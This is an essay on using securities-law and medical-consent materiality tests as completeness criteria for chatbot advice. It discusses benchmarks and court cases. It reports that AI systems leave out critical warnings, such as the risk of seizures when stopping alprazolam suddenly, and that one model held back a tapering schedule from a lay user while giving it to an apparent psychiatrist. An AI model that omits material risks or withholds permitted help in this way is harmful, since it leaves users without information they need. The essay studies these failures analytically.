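# Legal materiality and disclosure standards as completeness tests for AI advice

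## What it means for advice to leave something out

In law, a fact is material if it is important enough to the recipient's decision that leaving it out may be a fault. Companies that sell shares in the United States have duties to disclose such facts, and so do doctors in many places when they ask a patient to consent to treatment. AI systems now give advice on medicines and investments too, but researchers have no agreed way to decide what a complete answer must contain. The legal tests for materiality are one candidate.

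Suppose a woman has taken alprazolam, a sedative for panic disorder, every day for three years. She feels better and asks a chatbot whether she can stop. The chatbot replies that alprazolam treats anxiety and panic, that it causes drowsiness, that it is dangerous with alcohol, that long use can lead to dependence, and that many people come off it once they recover. All of this is true, but the reply omits that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. She throws away her remaining tablets that evening.

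### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

If the chatbot had written that alprazolam is safe with alcohol, anyone could have found the mistake by checking the drug's label. Software now does such checks in bulk. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a program splits a response into single claims, searches the web for documents on each, and marks the claim as supported or not. This method misses omissions because it checks only what the response states. The reply above omits the seizure warning, but it also omits the drug's price, its molecular weight and the name of the firm that first sold it. To separate the warning from these other facts, a checker needs an inclusion criterion, which is a stated test for which facts a piece of advice must contain.

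Some questions establish what a complete answer must include. If someone asks for the planets of the solar system, a reply that names only seven is incomplete. "Can I stop taking this?" doesn't specify which facts the answer should cover. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a paper on measuring how much of the relevant material an answer covers, notes that open-ended prompts often do not specify all the relevant facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, call it "practically impossible" to define a definite set of facts that a response should include.

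Researchers who measure completeness therefore have to choose a standard to measure against, and the result depends heavily on that choice. One early method counts facts. An answer with S verified facts scores min(S/K, 1), where K is a target that the evaluator picks in advance. With K set at five, the alprazolam reply gets the full score of 1. Dejl and colleagues replace the target with a collection of reference texts, which they assume holds all the key information. A language model discards the statements that seem irrelevant to the question, and the score is the share of the remaining statements that the answer covers. Unlike counting, this method identifies the missing facts, but it gives them all equal weight. If ten relevant statements remain and the answer covers nine, it scores 0.9 whether the missing one is the seizure warning or the usual tablet strength.

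Chen and colleagues wrote a separate list for every question. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about whatever is in view. Each comes with about 15 pass-or-fail checks in three tiers of importance, which a language model drafted from web research and human annotators revised. For 86% of the questions, part of the list is a pool from which a good answer needs only a certain number of the items, such as two dishes out of seven. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left 29.2% of the checks unaddressed and contradicted only 4.1%. The lists are careful, but each one serves a single question, and someone has to write it before grading can begin. *LongRecall* (2025), which proposes another scoring method, called the evaluation of completeness in fully open-ended settings a "grand challenge".

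Omissions also matter in practice, at least in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 AI systems on 100 cases drawn from real consultations between general physicians and specialists. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and across systems more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Readers have little defence against these omissions because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

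None of the benchmarks cited here found omission to be rare, but the proportion varies with the subject and with how evaluators count. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), missing critical information was the least common type of error, with a failure rate of 49.5% against 76.3% for incorrect treatment advice. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that outright errors predominated when 30 models determined the stage of a cancer, while omissions were more frequent in the initial work-up and in follow-up after treatment.

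### Why look to law

AI developers have also written inclusion criteria. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, defines lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Under the Spec, models should also be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". This wording resembles that of a disclosure statute. But "deliberately" narrows the definition considerably, because a model that merely fails to mention seizures has not deliberately withheld anything. Explicit instructions from the user, or from the business that builds on the model, can also override the principle.

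Anthropic's published account of the values it wants its model Claude to hold explicitly treats omission and falsehood differently. Claude has "a weak duty to proactively share information" and a stronger duty not to deceive. The weak duty can give way when the business deploying Claude has commercial reasons to withhold information, or when the information is not helpful enough to include.

These criteria are reasonable, but the developer drafts, interprets and can revise them, and a user harmed by an omission had no say in them. Law may offer more independent criteria. Courts have judged silence in high-stakes advice for decades, with lawyers on both sides probing the wording of each test. The two best-known tests are also based on what matters to the recipient. One covers what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the other covers what a reasonable person in the patient's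 position would find significant.

Courts developed materiality and disclosure tests to assign responsibility among people and companies after something had gone wrong. Screening millions of chatbot answers is a different job, which is a fair objection to borrowing the tests. Whether they suit that job depends largely on their legal form.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what complies, while a standard leaves that to later judgment. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with driving. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because the car's speed alone determines whether the driver broke it. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a standard, because someone has to consider the weather, the traffic and the road before deciding. For the alprazolam question, "mention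 the seizure risk in any answer about stopping this drug" would be a rule. "Tell the person whatever is important to the decision" would be a standard, as both legal tests are.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

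According to Korobkin, rules work well where the same dispute recurs, because lawmakers work out the answer once, while standards work well where the relevant facts vary widely from case to case. AI advice has both features, which makes it awkward to choose between them. Many people ask about the same common drugs, but each has a different medical history.

Rules and standards also blend into each other. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable. If a second court treats that decision as settling every case of missing heat, the standard now contains a small rule. Enough such decisions could turn much of a standard into something close to a checklist. A rule can also become more like a standard when judges keep adding unpredictable exceptions to it.

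### Four conditions for a checkable test

A completeness check is a procedure that takes a piece of advice and its context and returns a verdict on whether anything required is missing. An inclusion criterion is checkable if it supports a completeness check that meets four conditions:

1. The verdict follows a stated procedure.
2. Different checkers reach the same verdict.
3. The verdict comes before harm occurs.
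4. The check needs only information that the checker has.

A stated procedure is one that a second person could carry out from written instructions, such as "Pass if the answer names at least two of these seven dishes." A jury's deliberation mostly does not meet this definition. According to LSU Law's *Reasonable-Person Standard*, a short guide to the law of consent, jurors use their common sense to decide what they would have wanted to know about the treatment. The guide calls this approach "hardly less ambiguous" than the older one, which is based on what doctors customarily disclose.

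Wu and colleagues had three physicians independently rate how appropriate each possible action in a case was on a nine-point scale. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their scores fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. This suggests that experts given the same case and options can largely agree on what an answer needs. But eight language models had first proposed 17,278 options, which the researchers merged into 4,249 before the rating began. These options formed a candidate list, the set of facts or actions considered for inclusion before anyone tests their importance. An action that never reached the list could not count as missing.

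*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 clinical scenarios that scores harm from omissions separately from harm caused by dangerous statements. Two language models graded the same responses by different procedures and often disagreed about omissions. The model using the more structured procedure marked 551 responses as harmful omissions, but the other gave 477 of them (86.6%) a clean score. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.014, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

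Yet when two physicians applied the more lenient rubric by hand, they agreed with the model using it (kappas of 0.571 and 0.745) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.578), or better. Gringras traces the leniency to the rubric itself, which limits how harshly a grader can score a refusal that points the user to usable help, so agreement between graders doesn't show that the rubric is a good one.

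The biggest problem with a courtroom test is timing. A court reaches its verdict after the seizure, which is acceptable when the purpose is compensation. A check on a chatbot has to work after the chatbot drafts an answer and before the woman acts on it. The check has only seconds if it runs on every answer, but developers have longer if they test a model on sample questions before release.

The limit on information is easy to overlook, because the same answer can be complete for one person and incomplete for another. In one of Gringras's scenarios, a user takes alprazolam three times a day, has ten days of pills left, cannot find a doctor to renew the prescription, and already knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. A warning adds little for this person, who is asking how to taper the dose. Claude Opus repeated the warning in all five graded responses and suggested ways to get a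 temporary prescription, but gave no schedule. It did give one, five times out of five, when the request appeared to come from a psychiatrist. (The benchmark's own reference answer regards ten days as too short for a safe taper, so even here the missing item is open to argument.)

A checker that sees only the chatbot's answer cannot tell this user from the woman who threw her tablets away. Even with the whole conversation, it can tell them apart only if they typed the relevant details. A court would learn the details they didn't type from medical records and testimony.

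### Two kinds of error

A check can meet all four conditions and still be poor. Checking whether an answer contains the word *seizure* is a stated procedure that gives everyone the same result, runs instantly, and needs only the text. But it would pass an answer that wrongly says alprazolam has no connection with seizures.

A check can err by passing an incomplete answer or by failing a good answer because it lacks something that does not matter. If the structured procedure in *IatroBench* was right, the lenient rubric made the first error 477 times. Some designs encourage the second. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) prints the instructions for an AI checker whose task is to "find the smallest omission that could cause even very low level of harm". Wu and colleagues report a milder version, in which their automatic grader often scored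 an action as omitted when the answer had implied it. Juries may also lean toward the second error, since the LSU guide observes that a juror is more likely to add an item to the list of necessary information than to call another juror's concern unreasonable.

Long lists make false alarms more likely, even when the check on each item is fairly reliable. Suppose a check covers 15 facts, about the average in GAMUT, and wrongly marks a given fact as missing 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it will fail a complete answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

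Having models include everything doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave their 30 models the same cancer cases in broad and in detailed wording. Broad requests lowered the quality of decisions in every model. Detailed, checklist-like requests raised it, but made the answers less faithful to the patient's record and less compliant with safety requirements. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging completeness helped general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse. An inclusion criterion has to incorporate a judgment about stakes, such as how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one missing seizure warning.

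Official disclosure lists and formal versions of the legal tests mainly help show whether a check can follow a stated procedure. Surveys, experiments and court records help show whether different checkers would agree. Share prices react only after the news is out, so they are relevant to the timing of a check. Tests of AI systems show how well a checker can do before anyone acts on the advice, using only the conversation.

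## The reasonable investor test in securities law

The reasonable investor test took its present form in a dispute over a merger. In February 1969, National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. Five of National's nominees then joined TSC's ten-member board. That October, the board approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell everything it owned to National. TSC's shareholders would get National preferred shares and warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal in a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, and the shareholders approved it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the companies had left out facts about how far National controlled TSC and how good the terms were.

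### "Would" instead of "might"

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Northway on several of the omissions without a trial. It defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) reversed that ruling and set a higher threshold. An omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when voting.

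The change from "might" to "would" matters because nearly any fact might interest someone. A company can owe large damages for a material omission, so the Supreme Court worried that a low threshold could lead managers to mention everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A developer who penalised a chatbot for every conceivable omission would probably get answers full of trivial information too.

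An omitted fact is material if it would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, even if the shareholder would have voted the same way. The Court chose this standard partly because nobody can establish with certainty, after a merger, how the vote would have gone with better information. Since managers control what goes into the document, the Court resolved that doubt in favour of the shareholders. Judges therefore have to work out how a hypothetical shareholder would have weighed the fact, but not how the vote would have gone.

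The Court also framed the test as whether a reasonable investor would have seen the omitted fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available", meaning all the information already available to the recipient. Northway complained, for example, that the proxy statement failed to mention that National's president chaired TSC's board and that National's executive vice president chaired its executive committee. The Court could not call these chairmanships obviously important, because the document already disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else held more than 10%, that National's five nominees made up half the board, and what jobs the two men held at National. It added that omitting the 34% stake and the five nominees would have made the document misleading as a matter of law.

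Another omission shows how hard it can be to measure the importance of a missing fact. The companies reported that an investment bank had found the terms fair, partly because of the "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares. They didn't report a later letter in which the bank explained that it had valued National's warrants at about $3.50, when their market price was $5.25. At the share prices in the proxy statement, holders of TSC's common shares seemed to gain 22%, but with the warrants at $3.50, the gain fell to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that at the prices of early October, when they set the terms, the gain was still 14%. The Supreme Court left the matter for trial. Whether a checker judged the omission serious could depend on whether it compared the 22% with 2% or with 14%.

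A judge can declare an omission material without a trial only if it is so obviously important that "reasonable minds cannot differ". Other cases require what the Court called "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts, which it considered a job for the jury, or for the judge in a trial without one.

### Events that may never happen

The facts missing from TSC's proxy statement concerned events that had already happened. Companies also know about uncertain prospects, such as ore that might lie under a field or a merger that might fall through.

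The classic example is the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, sued a mining company and a group of its insiders. According to the court's opinion, the company's geologists surveyed more than 15,000 square miles from the air and found rock with unusual electrical conductivity near Timmins, Ontario. They drilled their first hole there in November 1963. The company kept the result quiet while it bought the surrounding land, and several employees bought the company's shares. In April 1964 the company announced a major deposit of copper and zinc, which *SEC Enforcement of the Rule 10b-5 Duty to Disclose Material Information*, a law review article on the case, ranks among the most significant mineral discoveries of the century.

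Although one drill hole could not prove that there was a mine, the Second Circuit held that the early drilling results were material because even a remote chance of so large a find could have affected the share price. For uncertain events, materiality depends on a balance between "the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its expected magnitude for the company.

The Supreme Court adopted this approach for mergers in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic's officers and directors began discussing a possible merger with another company, Combustion Engineering, in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

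Basic wanted the Court to adopt a bright-line rule that some lower courts already used. Under that rule, merger talks are immaterial until the two sides reach an "agreement in principle" on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected each of the three main justifications for the rule.

The first argument for a bright-line rule was that merger talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting a lower-court opinion, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fail. The second was that negotiations need secrecy. The Court replied that this may be a reason to let a company stay silent, but it doesn't affect whether investors would care about the talks. The third was that a bright-line rule is easy to follow. The Court agreed, but thought that a rule that treats one event as decisive will always cover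 too much or too little.

Courts have to judge from the facts whether merger talks are material. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and talks between senior people are evidence of the merger's probability. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of its magnitude. Lower courts had already worked in roughly this way, and the *Basic* opinion cites several of their decisions. One court found talks material four months before any agreement in principle. Another found an offer to negotiate immaterial because the target never acknowledged it and the bidder withdrew it within two days.

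The Court did not tell judges to multiply probability by magnitude, and it set no threshold. If judges did multiply, they would treat a one-in-ten chance of a merger paying $40 for a $20 share as a $20 gain times one-tenth. That gives $2, or a tenth of the share price, and most investors would presumably want to know about it. The Court quoted an advisory committee's view that it is "not possible to translate this into a numerical formula". Regulators and accountants have still tried percentages, which a later section covers. The Court also did not decide whether Basic's own talks were material, and sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider.

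### Materiality and the duty to speak

Basic could have avoided the lawsuit by saying "no comment". The *Basic* Court explained in a footnote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. A company can therefore be free not to mention even a highly material fact.

The wording that produces this result is in Rule 10b-5(b), which the SEC issued to enforce the main anti-fraud provision of US securities law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024) turns on its exact text. The rule makes the following unlawful in connection with buying or selling securities:

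- *"To make any untrue statement of a material fact"*. This clause covers falsehoods, but only about facts that matter.
- *"or to omit to state a material fact"*. If the rule stopped here, companies would have to disclose everything important that they knew.
- *"necessary in order to make the statements made"*. This clause limits the one before it. Someone who complains of an omission has to point to something that the company did say.
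- *"in the light of the circumstances under which they were made"*. The same words can be misleading in one setting and harmless in another. Jurors also have to judge materiality as things stood at the time, without hindsight.
- *"not misleading"*. Courts decide this from a reasonable investor's point of view.

Macquarie owned a business that stored oil and other liquids in large tanks, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued. An SEC regulation requires companies to describe known trends that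 are reasonably likely to affect their revenue, and the Second Circuit held that violating this requirement was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because a qualifying fact is missing, from pure omissions, in which a company says nothing about a fact and its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Its example of a half-truth from contract law was a seller of land who mentions two roads that may run near the property but leaves out a third that might cut through it.

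Suppose a carmaker knows that its only factory has failed a safety inspection and will have to close for six months. An investor asks how production is going, and the chief executive replies that the factory has just had its best quarter ever. That is a half-truth, and leaving out the failed inspection could support a legal claim. If the investor instead asks who will replace the retiring finance director and the chief executive gives only a name, leaving out the inspection is a pure omission. The closure matters equally to the investor in both cases. The chatbot's reply about alprazolam in the previous section resembles the answer about production, because "many people come off it once they recover" is true but suggests that stopping is safe.

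Half-truths are also easier to check for than pure omissions. A checker can take each statement in an answer, work out what a reader would infer from it, and look for known facts that contradict the inference. To find a pure omission, it needs a list of what the answer should contain. The law tends to impose liability for pure omissions where such a list exists. For example, the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public must contain specified information, and section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows buyers to sue if a material fact "required to be stated therein" is missing. The Court treated this wording as evidence that Congress knew how to penalise pure silence.

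Under the decision, a company that says nothing about a problem can be safer in a private Rule 10b-5(b) suit than one that says a little. Moab argued that this would give companies broad immunity. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. It expressly left open what makes a statement a misleading half-truth, which is the harder problem for anyone building a completeness check.

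### Opinions that leave out their basis

Advice is largely opinion, and a sincere opinion can mislead without stating a false fact. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under section 11.

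The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" rather than "the coffee is hot" allows that it might not be. But an opinion can imply facts about how the speaker reached it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, a reasonable investor may be misled, because investors expect such a statement to rest on some legal inquiry. The same is true if the company's lawyers advised the opposite, or if it knew the federal government disagreed.

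A speaker still does not have to list every fact that weighs against an opinion. In one of the Court's examples, six senior lawyers approve a practice while one junior colleague has doubts. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if he later proved right. Investors also read an opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it, and they expect more care in a formal filing than in an offhand remark. They infer more from a specific claim, too. Someone who says he believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably looked into it more closely than someone who says he believes there is enough stock to meet demand.

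After *Omnicare*, a checker looking for omissions therefore has to compare an opinion with what the speaker did to form it, as well as with the facts about its subject. If a chatbot says it believes a fund suits a retired teacher, she may reasonably assume that it took the fund's fees and risks into account. The decision concerned section 11, under which a buyer does not have to prove intent to deceive, and the Court stressed that the section's omissions clause "is not a general disclosure requirement".

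The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Pino v. Cardone Capital, LLC* (2025). Grant Cardone, a property entrepreneur, told followers on social media that they would earn 15% a year from his funds. According to the complaint, the SEC had written to him that these projections lacked support and should be removed from his offering documents. He removed them without objection but kept repeating them online without mentioning the letter. The trial court dismissed the claim over this omission because anyone could have found the letter in the SEC's public database. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a statement can omit a fact even if that fact is publicly available. The court ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the complaint is true, and under a provision that bars claims only by buyers who actually knew the truth.

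### Who the reasonable investor is

Whether that letter would have changed the total mix depends partly on which investor one imagines. Someone who bought into Cardone's funds after watching a video probably never searched an SEC database, so the letter could have been the most important fact available to them. A professional fund manager might have searched the database and already known about the letter, in which case mentioning it again would have added little.

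Courts have never fully settled who the reasonable investor is. One candidate is an average member of the public with some savings. The Supreme Court seems to have had something like this in mind in *Omnicare*, which repeatedly refers to an "ordinary investor", though this investor also knows the customs of the relevant industry and reads every disclaimer. Another candidate is savvier. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), the Ninth Circuit presumed that a reasonable investor has money at stake, acts with care and seeks out relevant information. A third candidate is the type of investor who actually trades in the market concerned, which might mean a small saver for Cardone's funds and a bank for complex derivatives.

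*Sneed* also shows that a fact can be vital to one audience and irrelevant to another. The case involved a warning letter from the US drug regulator that was central to healthcare providers. The court held that a duty to give clinicians specific instructions does not make those instructions relevant to investors. Neither *Sneed* nor *Pino* changed the test. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, which the court revised in December 2025, still uses the "substantial likelihood" and "total mix" wording of 1976.

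The same uncertainty affects the doctrine of puffery, under which courts treat vague optimism as immaterial because reasonable investors do not rely on it. In a 2024 case cited in the Ninth Circuit's commentary on the instruction, the court dismissed a biotechnology company's statements promoting a promising cure for COVID-19 as enthusiasm and corporate optimism. By contrast, the Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* that an executive who claims her televisions have the highest resolution on the market is making a "determinate, verifiable statement" and not just puffing. Investors discount a seller's enthusiasm because they know the seller wants their money. Someone who asks a chatbot for neutral advice has less reason to discount "this is a great fund", so applying the doctrine unchanged to AI advice would be risky.

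Rose, in *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law* (2017), calls the reasonable investor "at best a shadowy figure" and argues that it is vaguer than the standard on which it is based, the reasonable person of tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Tort law adopted an imaginary person because, if the law judged people only by their own best judgment, liability would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", as an English court put it. The standard works reasonably well in tort law because jurors know from everyday life what careful driving looks like.

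Most jurors have no such shared experience of investing, so Rose thinks they need expert witnesses. But an expert needs to know which investor to describe. Rose compares this with professional negligence, where the law sets the standard as a reasonable practitioner in the defendant's field and experts explain what that person would do. Securities law doesn't specify which investor is the standard. The stakes are also much higher than in an ordinary tort case, because thousands of investors can combine their claims. Uncertainty about the standard therefore pushes companies to settle weak cases, to withhold useful information in case it proves misleading, or to disclose too many trivial details in case they have missed something.

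The Supreme Court was less concerned about this in *Omnicare*, where it observed that many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think, and that courts have applied them to misrepresentation for decades "with no apparent trouble". But in *TSC*, *Basic*, *Macquarie*, *Omnicare* and *Pino*, the trial court and the first appeals court to review its decision disagreed at least in part. These cases aren't a fair sample, since obvious cases rarely get that far and some of the disagreements were about the meaning of a statute. Still, they give little reason to expect that two checkers working from the same wording would usually agree on hard cases.

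Even so, Rose does not want to replace the standard with bright-line rules. Companies have long asked for such rules, often based on percentages of revenue or profit, but both the SEC and the Supreme Court have refused. The Court feared that a fixed test would become a roadmap for fraud, because anyone planning a deception could stay just within the limit. Rose accepts that bright-line rules would leave loopholes, and adds that nobody can measure whether the added certainty would be worth the fraud they allowed.

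Rose proposes that the SEC or Congress specify who the reasonable investor is, for instance a retail investor or a market professional, and leave the rest of the test flexible. Similarly, the developer of a completeness check could write down whose decision the advice is meant to serve before deciding what the advice must contain.

Rose also wants judges to hear expert evidence before trial, because juries almost never apply the test. Of nearly 5,000 securities class actions filed from the end of 1995 to 2016, only 21 went to trial. Judges often dismiss claims earlier by ruling that an omission is immaterial as a matter of law, and critics object that these rulings are based on little more than a judge's hunch about how investors behave.

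## The reasonable patient test in medical law

Medical law is more specific than securities law about whose viewpoint counts. Its reasonable person is someone in the patient's position, with the same illness and circumstances. An American appeals court set out this test in 1972, and the UK's highest court adopted a version of it in 2015. Before these decisions, judges mostly relied on doctors to say how much a patient needed to know.

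### When doctors set the standard

The older approach is the professional standard, under which a doctor must disclose what responsible doctors would customarily disclose. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a woman sued over severe injuries from cobalt radiation she received after breast cancer surgery. The Supreme Court of Kansas held that her doctor had a duty to explain the hazards, but only as far as a reasonable medical practitioner would have in similar circumstances.

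The English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. He complained, among other things, that nobody had warned him. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. A doctor can meet this *Bolam* test even if other responsible doctors would have acted differently.

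In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered for the first time whether doctors have a legal duty to disclose the risks of treatment they recommend. An operation had damaged Amy Sidaway's spinal cord, and her surgeon had not warned her of that risk. She lost, but the five judges gave four different explanations of the law. Lord Diplock applied the *Bolam* test to warnings as he would to surgery, and thought that mentioning risks could only deter patients from treatment they needed. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide, and would have required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. Lord Templeman wanted patients to have enough information for a balanced judgment.

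Lord Bridge, joined by Lord Keith, took a middle position. He left disclosure mainly to medical evidence, but said a judge could overrule the doctors if a warning was "so obviously necessary to an informed choice" that no prudent doctor would omit it. His example was a 10% risk of a stroke. He added that a doctor must answer truthfully and fully when a patient asks about specific risks. Scottish courts later treated this compromise as the *Bolam* test with narrow exceptions.

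### *Canterbury* and *Cobbs*

The best-known American decision adopting the reasonable patient test is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959, 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury had a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra, for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not mention the risk of paralysis. When Canterbury's mother called to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

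Spence testified that paralysis could follow about 1% of laminectomies, even without a fall. He considered it bad practice to tell patients about this risk, because many would refuse an operation they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence and the hospital without letting the jury decide. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial.

The court rejected the professional standard for several reasons. It doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosing risks, and suspected that medical witnesses might just describe what they would do themselves. It also thought patients differ too much for a general custom to fit them all. Above all, a standard based on medical custom would let the profession control the information patients need to make their own decisions.

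Under the court's test, a risk is material when a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably attach significance to "the risk or cluster of risks" in deciding about the treatment. The court explained in a footnote that it included clusters because two risks together may put a patient off when neither would alone. A completeness check that considers each missing risk separately could therefore pass an answer that leaves out several modest risks.

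The court accepted that patients would be best served if doctors had to disclose whatever each of them would find significant. It rejected this test because doctors would have to guess what that was. But they can use their experience to anticipate how an average, reasonable patient would react.

Materiality depends on both the probability of an injury and its severity, much as it does for uncertain events in securities law. The *Canterbury* court set no threshold for disclosure, but it collected results from other cases. Courts had required disclosure of a 3% chance of death, paralysis or other injury, and of a 1% chance of hearing loss. They had not held doctors liable for omitting a 1.5% chance of losing an eye, a 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 chance of a perforated oesophagus, or a 1 in 800,000 chance of a serious blood disorder. The hearing and eye decisions seem inconsistent, perhaps partly because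 they came from different courts.

The judges left the jury to decide whether Spence should have disclosed the 1% risk of paralysis. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) reports that the jury eventually found against Canterbury.

Later in 1972, the Supreme Court of California adopted a similar test in *Cobbs v. Grant*. Cobbs lost his spleen after ulcer surgery, a complication in about 5% of such operations, and his surgeon had not discussed the risk. The court emphasised the patient's "abject dependence upon and trust in his physician" for information.

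Every US jurisdiction now has some law of informed consent, but Koch reports that only half use the patient test. Her count relies on a 2006 article, so the exact balance may have changed. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a patient could present evidence that her surgeon should have disclosed his limited experience and compared his likely results with those of experienced surgeons. Hospital and doctors' associations responded to this and similar cases by lobbying for a change, and in 2013 the legislature restored the professional standard, which is based on the reasonable physician. A developer who wanted to build the American standard into a chatbot would have to choose between the patient test and the professional one.

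### Rogers, Montgomery and the choice of risk

The High Court of Australia adopted a patient-based test in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker was almost blind in one eye, and her surgeon operated on it without warning her that the operation could cause inflammation in the other. The inflammation developed, and she lost nearly all her sight. *Achieving good‐quality consent* (Normahani, Sounderajah et al., 2020) gives the risk as 1 in 14,000. Many patients might ignore a risk that small, but it mattered to Whitaker because she had only one good eye, and she had anxiously questioned her surgeon about the risks.

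The UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. The babies of diabetic mothers are often large and broad-shouldered, so their shoulders may stick after the head has emerged, which is called shoulder dystocia. Both sides agreed that the risk of this for diabetic mothers was 9–10%. Montgomery had told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia, because she thought serious harm to the baby very unlikely and expected that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. The baby's shoulder stuck, and he was short of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

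The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because they concentrated on the risk of grave injury to the baby. According to the judgment, in cases of shoulder dystocia involving diabetic mothers, the risk of nerve damage to the arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death was less than 0.1%. The Supreme Court concentrated on shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency in which doctors may have to push the baby's head back inside or cut through a joint in the mother's pelvis. On that basis, the court had "no doubt" that McLellan should have disclosed the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia and discussed a caesarean.

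The same birth therefore carried a risk of nearly one in ten or of less than one in a thousand, depending on which event the judges counted. Even a specialist paper can confuse these figures. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* (Kwok, Ip and Lee, 2023) gives 9–10%, the risk of shoulder dystocia, as the chance that the baby would be seriously injured. Anyone who builds a candidate list for a completeness check also has to choose which events to count. If the list for a diabetic pregnancy contains only "cerebral palsy" and not "shoulder dystocia", a checker may reasonably conclude that nothing important is missing.

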